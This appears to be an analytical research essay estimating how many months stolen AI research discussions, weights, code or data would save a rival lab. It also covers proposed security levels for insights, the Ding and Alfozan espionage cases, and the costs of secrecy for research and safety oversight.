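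Some pressures push AI companies to disclose more. A California law, SB 53, already requires them to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Employees or the public might demand more openness after a serious accident. But a company can report on risks without explaining how it trained its models.

This kind of secrecy would block several legal ways of learning from a competitor. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use, and they may not realise that an approach works if nobody releases a product based on it. Stealing a forum's research discussions would then give a rival a longer head start than it does today, provided the rival had enough chips to use what it learned.

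## Estimating the months saved by stolen AI discussions

No one has measured how many months stolen research discussions would save a rival AI company, but a rough formula can show what the answer depends on and how large it is likely to be. The formula below is an original illustration with assumed inputs, not a published forecast.

### The inputs

- The know-how lead is how many months the rival's methods are behind the leader's. The example uses six months, a round number close to the measured lag of the best Chinese models, although a lag in finished models is not the same as a lag in know-how.
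- The recoverable share is how much of that lead the rival can get from text. The example uses half.
- The delay is the time the rival needs to find the useful passages, test them and make them work.
- The shelf life is how long after the theft the rival would have had everything in the notes anyway. The example uses six months here too, because a rival that stays six months behind learns today's methods in six months.
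- The rival's computing power matters in two ways: how much it has, and how fast that amount is growing.

The recoverable share is the hardest input to estimate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

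Discussions can probably convey most changes to a model's design, but a good dataset is far too large to fit in a message. If the discussions conveyed all of the design improvements and a quarter of the data improvements, the recoverable share would be about half. This estimate is rough because Patel and Han studied published methods at a small scale and left out reinforcement learning.

### From a six-month lead to five weeks

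The halving of computing needs every eight months that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite amounts to about a threefold improvement in methods a year. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows about fifteenfold a year. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The rival recovers half of a six-month lead, which is three months of progress in methods.
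2. At threefold a year, three months of progress multiplies efficiency by 3^(3/12), or about 1.3. The rival can now get the same result with about a quarter less computing power.
3. At fifteenfold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.3 in 12 × ln 1.3 ÷ ln 15 months, or about 1.2 months.

The stolen notes contain three months of progress in methods, but each of those months is worth only about 0.41 months of total progress, so the theft saves the rival about 1.2 months, or five weeks. The rival's computing power would have kept growing without the theft, and its own chips and research together would soon have produced the same improvement.

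The calculation excludes the time it takes to train a model, because the rival would spend that time with or without the notes.

### A two-month delay, and a spy who stays

Now suppose the rival needs two months to make the stolen methods work. In that time it also learns, by its usual routes, the oldest two months of the six-month lead that the leader had at the time of the theft, so only four months of that lead are still new to it. Half of that is two months of progress in methods, which is equivalent to about 0.8 months of total progress, or 25 days.

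If the rival starts its next training run later than that, a single theft is worth even less. A spy with continuing access keeps supplying newer methods, so the benefit doesn't fade.

| Start of the training run | Time saved by a single theft | Time saved by continuing access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months after the theft | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 4 months after | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months after | None | 0.8 months |
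| 12 months after | None | 0.8 months |

A rival with continuing access stays 25 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but this advantage doesn't keep growing. The rival gradually loses it once the access ends. But an employee who can answer questions might raise the recoverable share to 70% and cut the delay to one month, which would increase the saving to 1.4 months.

The table may underestimate how much a rival gains from a single theft. If stolen notes free the rival's researchers to work on something new, some of the benefit lasts beyond the notes' shelf life. At most, the rival would keep the whole 1.2 months.

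### What a shortage of chips costs

A rival with the leader's methods but only a tenth of its computing power is where the leader was when its effective compute was ten times smaller. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that was 12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 15 months ago, or about ten months. The stolen notes make up for little of this gap, reducing the tenfold compute shortage to the equivalent of a 7.6-fold one.

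The rival would have to recover about 25 months of progress in methods to make up fully for a tenfold shortage. If text carries only half of what the leader knows, the leader would need to be more than four years ahead for the rival to recover that much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen insights can let a rival leapfrog such shortages, but on these numbers that would take an exceptional haul, and an ordinary one would fall far short.

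A shortage of chips is the main limit on many Chinese companies, much as a shortage of uranium was for the Soviet bomb project. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that export controls and weak domestic chip production were holding these companies back. American companies, it said, would soon have data centres with millions of chips each. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though smuggled chips or rented computing power could help Chinese companies. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening".

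A shortage of chips also slows a rival's own research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and check new methods. Some improvements, such as better ways to spread training over many chips, need little total computation but a lot of hardware to test. A rival without that hardware would take longer to find such methods itself, so stolen notes about them would stay useful for longer.

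The ten-month figure can be far too high because the formula leaves out distillation and a rival's own inventions. These probably helped DeepSeek follow o1 within four months despite having far fewer chips. The formula is therefore better for comparing the effects of theft and chips than for predicting when a particular company will catch up.

### Changing the inputs

The whole calculation fits on one line:

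Months saved = L × s × (1 − d/H) × ln M ÷ ln(M × C)

L is the know-how lead, s is the recoverable share, d is the delay, and H is the shelf life, with times in months. M is the yearly growth in methods, and C is the yearly growth in the rival's computing power. In the example, M is 3 and C is 5. If the delay is longer than the shelf life, the theft saves the rival no time.

| Inputs | Months saved |
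|---|---|
| The example, with a two-month delay | 0.8 |
| Lead and shelf life of 12 months | 2.0 |
| Lead and shelf life of 2.5 months | 0.1 |
| Recoverable share of 90% | 1.5 |
| Recoverable share of 25% | 0.4 |
| Delay of two weeks | 1.1 |
| Delay of four months | 0.4 |
| Shelf life of 12 months, lead still six | 1.0 |
| Rival's computing power only doubles each year | 1.2 |
| Rival's computing power does not grow | 2.0 |
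| Lead and shelf life of 12 months, share of 90%, delay of two weeks | 4.2 |
| The same, and no growth in computing power | About 10 |

The 2.5-month lead is Buck Shlegeris's guess at how far ahead AI company staff are. A two-month delay uses up most of that lead, so the theft saves about three days.

No single change raises the saving much above two months. A saving of ten months requires a long lead, very informative notes, engineers who can use them almost at once, and a rival that cannot get more chips.

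In the rows on computing power, a rival with no new chips can improve only through better methods, so two months of stolen progress saves it the full two months. Chip controls therefore leave a rival further behind but also increase the time it saves from each theft. This fits the argument in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that restricting information and restricting materials might reinforce each other.

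Even the leaders' computing power does not grow smoothly. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, describes a pause in the growth of the largest training runs, partly because companies ran out of chips. A run with 100 times the computing power of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000. Stolen methods would have saved a rival more time during such a pause than during a year of fivefold growth.

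### When progress speeds up

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The figures suggest that AI progress has become much faster, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

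Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Three months of progress at the new rate lower the loss about as much as 21 months did at the old rate.

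The sevenfold increase cannot go straight into the formula, because the loss reflects both methods and computing power. Suppose instead a smaller change, in which methods improve twice as fast as in the example, or ninefold a year instead of threefold. That is close to the tenfold gains that AI companies are rumoured to achieve, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026).

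If progress speeds up but the rival is still six months behind, those six months contain more progress, and the theft saves 1.2 months instead of 0.8 after a two-month delay. But if the rival speeds up too, it may find the same methods in three months instead of six. The two-month delay then uses up most of the notes' shelf life, and the theft saves only 0.3 months, or about nine days.

The sudden fall in loss could have other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated ordinary research and some unused computing power all at once.

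If gw is right, OpenAI's discussions in late 2025 may have contained far more unused know-how than a rival could have inferred from its released models. Half of two years' progress in methods would give a rival that had found none of it the equivalent of almost five months of total progress.

### Methods that work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important methods help more as training runs get larger. So far, the calculation has instead treated a stolen method as equally useful to everyone.

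In an experiment with small language models, transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power than LSTMs, the older type they replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. By contrast, a set of later refinements to the transformer helped about equally at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, which used about 10²² arithmetic operations. They estimate methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient at that scale since 2012. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain was perhaps only 20-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla result on balancing model size against the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the large-scale gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

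These figures allow a rough estimate of how much different rivals could use. If the gain rises steadily between the two scales, it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. The table converts this into yearly growth and into the value of the three months of progress in methods that the thief recovers in the example.

| Who uses the method | Yearly improvement in methods | Gain from three stolen months |
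|---|---|---|
| A leader of 2023 | 2.1 times | 20% |
| A rival with a tenth of its computing power | 1.9 times | 18% |
| A team training tiny models | 1.3 times | 7% |

A rival with a tenth of the chips, such as a large Chinese company, would therefore still get nearly all the benefit of an average stolen method. A university group or small start-up would lose much more of the benefit, because its models are thousands or millions of times smaller.

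Individual methods can depend on scale far more than the average does. In a mixture of experts, only part of a model processes each piece of text. In Davidson's made-up example, this design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If both companies' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, stealing the design would save the smaller one about 13 days and the larger one about six months.

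Small companies can still use some methods fully. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) reports that combining several techniques that work at any scale made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient to train. Methods meant for large models made the small ones worse in the same experiments. A rival that tested such a method only on small models might therefore discard the best idea in the stolen notes.

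A rival that added up every small improvement reported in the leader's forum messages would also overestimate their combined value. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separately measured gains of the changes they tested and got 21.7x, but the gain was only 7.9x when they combined the changes in one model.

These results come from models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs depend heavily on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress.

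### Scale or a single idea

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that espionage matters less when scale drives progress and more when a few key ideas do. The formula gives the same result at the extremes. Stolen methods would save no time if all progress came from more chips, but a single stolen message could remove the whole lead if one short idea separated the leader from everyone else.

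Scale and ideas tend to complement each other. The transformer and the Chinchilla result were both simple enough to explain in a conversation, and both were worth most to companies with a lot of chips. If the next great idea is similar, the most dangerous thief will be a rival that already has the computing power to use it.

Reasoning models are a more recent example of a single idea that mattered greatly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run. At a growth rate of fifteenfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of progress. That is more than eight times the 1.2 months in the original example, and enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

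Pretraining loss barely reflects this kind of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

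The formula fails for a rival that lacks only one such idea. Suppose the rival would have found a tenfold improvement on its own in six months, but stolen notes let it use the improvement after one month. The theft brings the first models based on the idea forward by five months. This gain can't be estimated from average growth rates, because they spread the idea's benefit evenly over years without a comparable advance.

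Even a well-informed company may take a long time to use a new idea fully. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations. Anthropic knew by September 2024 that this approach worked. If this explanation is right, Anthropic lacked something else for about a year, such as practical know-how or computing power. Stolen discussions could have supplied the know-how but not the computing power.

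A new approach can also make old secrets worthless. A rival might spend two months rebuilding a stolen training method just as the leader replaces it, and end up further behind than if it had worked on the replacement.

### When AI does the research

Assuming constant growth rates also stops making sense if AI greatly speeds up AI research, which may already be happening. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

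Suppose the leader's methods begin to improve twice as fast while the rival's continue to improve at the old rate. After a year, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months of progress at the old rate. Half of that lead would save the rival 3.7 months before any delay, three times as much as in the original example. If the acceleration keeps building on itself, the lead grows even faster. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year.

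METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

A rival would still need chips to benefit from the stolen discussions. Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Notes on how to organise thousands of AI systems doing research might be the most valuable part of a stolen forum, but a company that can run only a few hundred would benefit much less from them.

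## Which AI lab assets most need protection

Stolen research discussions would probably save a well-equipped rival weeks or a few months. A lab also has models, code, data and staff to protect. Strict security slows research, so the lab cannot guard everything equally and has to decide which thefts would hurt it most.

### What each asset gives a thief

The table compares five kinds of asset. Training environments are simulated tasks with automatic grading, which developers use for reinforcement learning.

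| Asset | Gain at once | Gain for later models | What else the thief needs | How hard to guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model | Little, unless the model can do AI research | Chips to run it | Easiest, because a lab can keep the file on a few servers |
| Discussions and designs | Warnings, and a list of what works | Large, until others find the same methods | Chips, data and engineers | Very hard, because many people use them and a short message can hold a secret |
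| Training code | Programs that run after some adaptation | Large, until the lab rewrites them | Similar chips, and engineers who can adapt the code | Hard, because engineers change it every day |
| Data and training environments | Material for the next training run | Large, because several models can learn from the same material | Chips for training | Mixed, because text collections are bulky but environments may be small |
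| Key staff | Answers to questions | Largest, because they keep having ideas | A lab for them to work in | Hardest, because they are free to leave |

Only the model weights give a thief a finished product, and running them takes little equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a 2-terabyte model. A small company could rent that many, though serving millions of customers would take far more.

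Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas weights only let a thief use one example of it. How much this difference matters depends on how long each stays useful. If a rival is six months behind, stolen weights give it the leader's best model six months early, while stolen notes might save it five weeks. After six months, the rival would have had an equally good model anyway, so the stolen weights are worth little. But the notes lose their value just as quickly if the rival would also have learned the methods within six months, so insights outlast weights only when other labs are slow to find them.

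Training code gives a rival methods it can run, including choices nobody thought to write down. AI agents in the RECLAIM test did better with papers that came with code.

Better data has driven much of the recent progress in pretraining, so a good dataset would be valuable to a rival. But twenty trillion tokens of text, at about four characters each, would fill 80 terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice. A thief might do better to steal the program that filters the text, which is tiny by comparison.

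A researcher who changes employers can judge which old notes still apply, and the old lab loses the researcher as well as the secret. California law voids most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Good pay and interesting work probably do more to keep researchers than any security measure.

### Doubts about the value of stolen weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal blog post, Banerjee gives several reasons a thief might gain little. A thief with fewer chips than OpenAI could not match its prices, so selling access to the stolen model would not be profitable. If the model was still unreleased, OpenAI could release it and undercut the thief. Another country might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but open-weight models only a few months behind would lower the price.

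The weights also reveal little about how a lab made the model, apart from its architecture. Banerjee mentions one exception, which is that a thief might get the model to repeat the lab's internal documents if the lab had trained it on them. A reader of the post doubted that today's models contain such material.

Most of these arguments are about money, so they apply less to a terrorist group or government that wants to remove a model's safeguards and use it to develop weapons or spy on citizens. Such a thief may never train a model of its own, so OpenAI's research discussions could be almost useless to it.

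Banerjee's other main exception is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. Such a model is now plausible, since AI appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic.

Suppose a stolen model doubles the speed at which a rival improves its methods, and the rival would otherwise have had an equally good model six months later. In those six months, the rival makes a year's progress in methods. If methods normally improve threefold a year and effective compute grows fifteenfold, the extra progress is worth about 2.4 months of growth in effective compute, twice what the stolen notes saved before accounting for any delay. A rival short of chips would gain less, because it could run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of its ideas.

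### Secrets first or the whole chain

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, argued that labs' algorithmic secrets needed the strongest protection years before model weights did. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the training recipe, and the model would soon be out of date. But the labs were already working out the methods for far more powerful models, and a thief could steal those methods right away.

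He estimated that stealing the secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he thought American export controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs.

The tenfold figure looks too high for a theft today. Aschenbrenner assumed that methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a thief would have to steal all of two years' progress to gain that much. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the best Chinese models have mostly been about three to eight months behind. At his rate, stealing every method developed in six months would be worth less than doubling computing power.

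The gap may be small because the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner warned they would within one to two years, but published papers, distillation and the Chinese companies' own research could also explain it. Nothing public shows that any of the Chinese companies' progress came from a stolen secret.

Aschenbrenner also made an exception for some weights. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could immediately use it to automate its own research. He and Banerjee therefore largely agree about which weights matter. By Aschenbrenner's own argument, weights become a higher priority to protect as AI does more of the research.

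Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expects weak security to make rivals more equal. If every company can steal the others' methods and models, a research lead matters little, and the companies with the most chips have the advantage. A company that trails in research but has plenty of chips would therefore gain the most from a leader's poor security.

Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn, who both gave evidence to American lawmakers and their advisers in April 2026, treated the whole chain, from researchers' knowledge to chipmaking machines, as needing protection. A rival will look for whatever it lacks, so securing one asset perfectly may only lead it to pursue another.

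Unreleased models that speed up research are a sensible first choice for protection, because they are valuable and few employees need to copy the model files. The newest methods that outsiders can't work out from a product come next, along with the code that implements them. Most everyday research messages would help a rival very little, so ordinary good security is probably enough for them.

### Five levels of security for insights

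In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for insights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below it.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's rough resources | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
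| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | No personal devices for research, labels on documents, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Rules on travel, relationships, publications and where people may work from home |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No remote work, restricted travel and perhaps living on site |

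A disloyal employee has far less money than a criminal group but belongs at level 3 because he is already inside the lab. According to the study, even a lab at level 5 could plausibly claim only to stop most attacks.

These levels are in addition to the protection of weights, for which RAND has a separate scale. A lab might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. This combination also disrupts researchers' work less. From level 2 of the weights scale up, a lab keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, which most staff would hardly notice. It cannot confine ideas to servers in the same way, because researchers discuss them all day.

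Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading labs may already meet the first two levels. At level 3 the rules begin to interfere with work, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. Level 4 would change daily life at a lab. Staff would need approval to publish research, and they would have to report certain relationships and pass through a check when leaving secure rooms. Nobody could access the most sensitive insights alone.

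Level 4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A leading lab could run its own model inside the secure network, so the restriction would be a smaller burden for OpenAI than for a start-up that rents its AI from another company.

At level 5, the lab would keep its most valuable insights on computers with no connection to the outside world. It could not relax the rules even if its systems broke down. Suitable buildings might take years to approve and build, and the lab would probably need the government's help, so it would have to start before an attack.

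The twenty experts who advised on the study agreed about the basic measures and the danger from insiders, but not about the expensive measures. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such rooms were worth the money. Only one of the twenty was an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the panel was better placed to judge whether the measures would stop a spy than how they would affect research.

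Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each lab decide which insights deserve which level of security. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest question open, since a lab can't choose a level without some idea of how much harm the insight's theft would do.

### How many people need to know

Compartmentalisation is the main defence in the study. At level 2, it is only a habit of not sharing sensitive work too widely. At level 3, the lab draws up formal compartments, each with its own list of members and confidentiality agreement, and software keeps everyone else out. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

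The AI 2027 security forecast estimated that about 1,000 people have broad access to a leading lab's insights. But Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement any one breakthrough, even if more need to know the general idea.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab employs 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking what they know in a given year, through carelessness or on purpose. A secret that all of them know has a 63% chance of leaking that year, compared with 3% for a secret that only 30 know. If each secret is limited to a small group, someone will probably still leak something, but the leak will contain only a small part of what the lab knows.

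The same applies to hackers. If every employee can read the whole research forum, a thief needs only one employee's account.

Situational Awareness cites trading firms as evidence that companies can keep such secrets. People in the business told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is hearsay, and a trading firm that loses a secret has little reason to tell anyone. But it suggests that companies can protect valuable ideas that are quick to explain without military rules.

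AI agents could undo much of this work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI tool with access to a company's code may reveal information to people who should not have it. A lab would have to limit what its agents can access, and who can read their logs, as carefully as it limits what its staff can access.

Compartments also stop useful ideas from spreading, so a lab that divides its research too finely keeps those ideas from its own researchers. Ten teams form 45 pairs, and any pair might have something useful to share. A team that improves a data filter may not know that another team's training run is failing because of bad data. Similarly, many physicists in the Soviet bomb project who could have used the stolen papers never saw them.

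### What the court cases show

No court case has yet shown how much time stolen AI secrets saved a rival. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023.

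The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, so they were closer to training code and system designs than to weights or a research forum. While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

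In August, a judge threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

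In October, the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, describes the theft as apparently meant to benefit Chinese firms. But the sanctions law covers people who take part in a theft as well as those who benefit from it, so the sanctions do not prove that any of the five benefited. None of these reports mentions a product that Ding's company or any other rival built with the stolen material.

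In the latest case, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room on 30 September 2026, and the FBI later arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He faces a charge of intercepting conversations or trying to, a different offence from stealing trade secrets. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. OpenAI did not say in that statement whether the device had recorded any research discussions.

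Prosecutors also say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

In November, a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited a lack of evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete.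 No court has decided whether he is guilty, and no public evidence shows that a rival received anything.

Criminal cases are poor evidence of what a theft was worth. Prosecutors have to prove that someone took a secret, but not that a competitor made good use of it. Courts also see only the thieves who get caught, who may be clumsier than the rest. The Stasi informant Hans Rehder, for example, was never caught.

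### Slower research

Security measures can reduce a lab's lead more than a spy would. Aschenbrenner considers a lab whose security measures slow it down by 10%. In a year it loses 1.2 months of progress in methods, which is worth about half a month of total progress at the growth rates used above. A rival with continuing access to the lab's discussions might stay a constant 0.8 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. The lab's loss from the slowdown matches that gain after about 20 months and keeps growing.

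A lab with a long lead can justify much stricter rules than one whose competitors are close behind. If the lab is 12 months ahead, its notes are very informative and a rival can use them within two weeks, the theft saves the rival about four months. The rules would have to slow the lab's work for more than eight years to delay it by as much.

Aschenbrenner replies that keeping research at 90% of its speed is far better for the country than having everything stolen. He accepts that a single company would weigh this differently, because its American competitors would not slow down with it, so he sees a case for all the labs accepting the burden together. He also argues that labs will suffer less if they tighten security gradually than if the government suddenly forces them to in an emergency.

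The comparison with having everything stolen overstates the value of secrecy, because a thief has to understand and test what it steals, and cannot copy the lab's chips. But secrecy sometimes takes little effort. Situational Awareness recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and others wanted to keep research on nuclear fission secret, while Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish them.

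A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The Germans might have caught the mistake if they had seen Fermi's figures. Their bomb project had other problems and might have failed anyway, but withholding one measurement did the Americans almost no harm.

### Safety, suspicion and old secrets

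Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab's models are safe. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research to avoid helping competitors, so readers had to take the conclusions partly on trust. A company could cite competition in the same way to hide something embarrassing.

A lab can often describe how a model misbehaved without explaining how it trained the model. It can also let outside evaluators see secret material under the same rules as its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 up, which would help if managers hid a safety problem. But at level 4 the company also reviews what employees publish and sets rules for their social media, which could discourage them from speaking up.

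Fear of spies can lead people to suspect others because of where they were born. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950, the American government accused him of having been a communist and took away his security clearance. It never charged him with spying, but kept him under partial house arrest for about five years. In 1955 it let him go to China, which gained an experienced scientist who could teach others what they couldn't learn from documents. He led the development of the country's missiles.

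AI labs could repeat the mistake, especially as both Ding and Alfozan are foreign nationals. Driving away the Chinese researchers who now settle in the United States would give Chinese companies skills they struggle to hire for.

Labs need to watch for disloyal employees, but nationality is a poor guide to who they are. Ted Hall, the Los Alamos spy, was born in New York. A lab can instead limit what every employee can see and investigate anyone who copies files they don't need for their work. Foreign governments may put more pressure on people with family in their country. This may justify some extra care, which should include help for employees who report such pressure.

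Secrecy rules also tend to stay in force after the information stops being sensitive. The CIA released First World War recipes for invisible ink only in 2011. Officials may get into trouble for releasing a secret too early, but rarely for keeping it too long.

Outdated secrecy rules would do more damage in AI, where many insights lose their value within months. A lab could give each secret an expiry date and lift the restrictions sooner if someone else publishes the same method.
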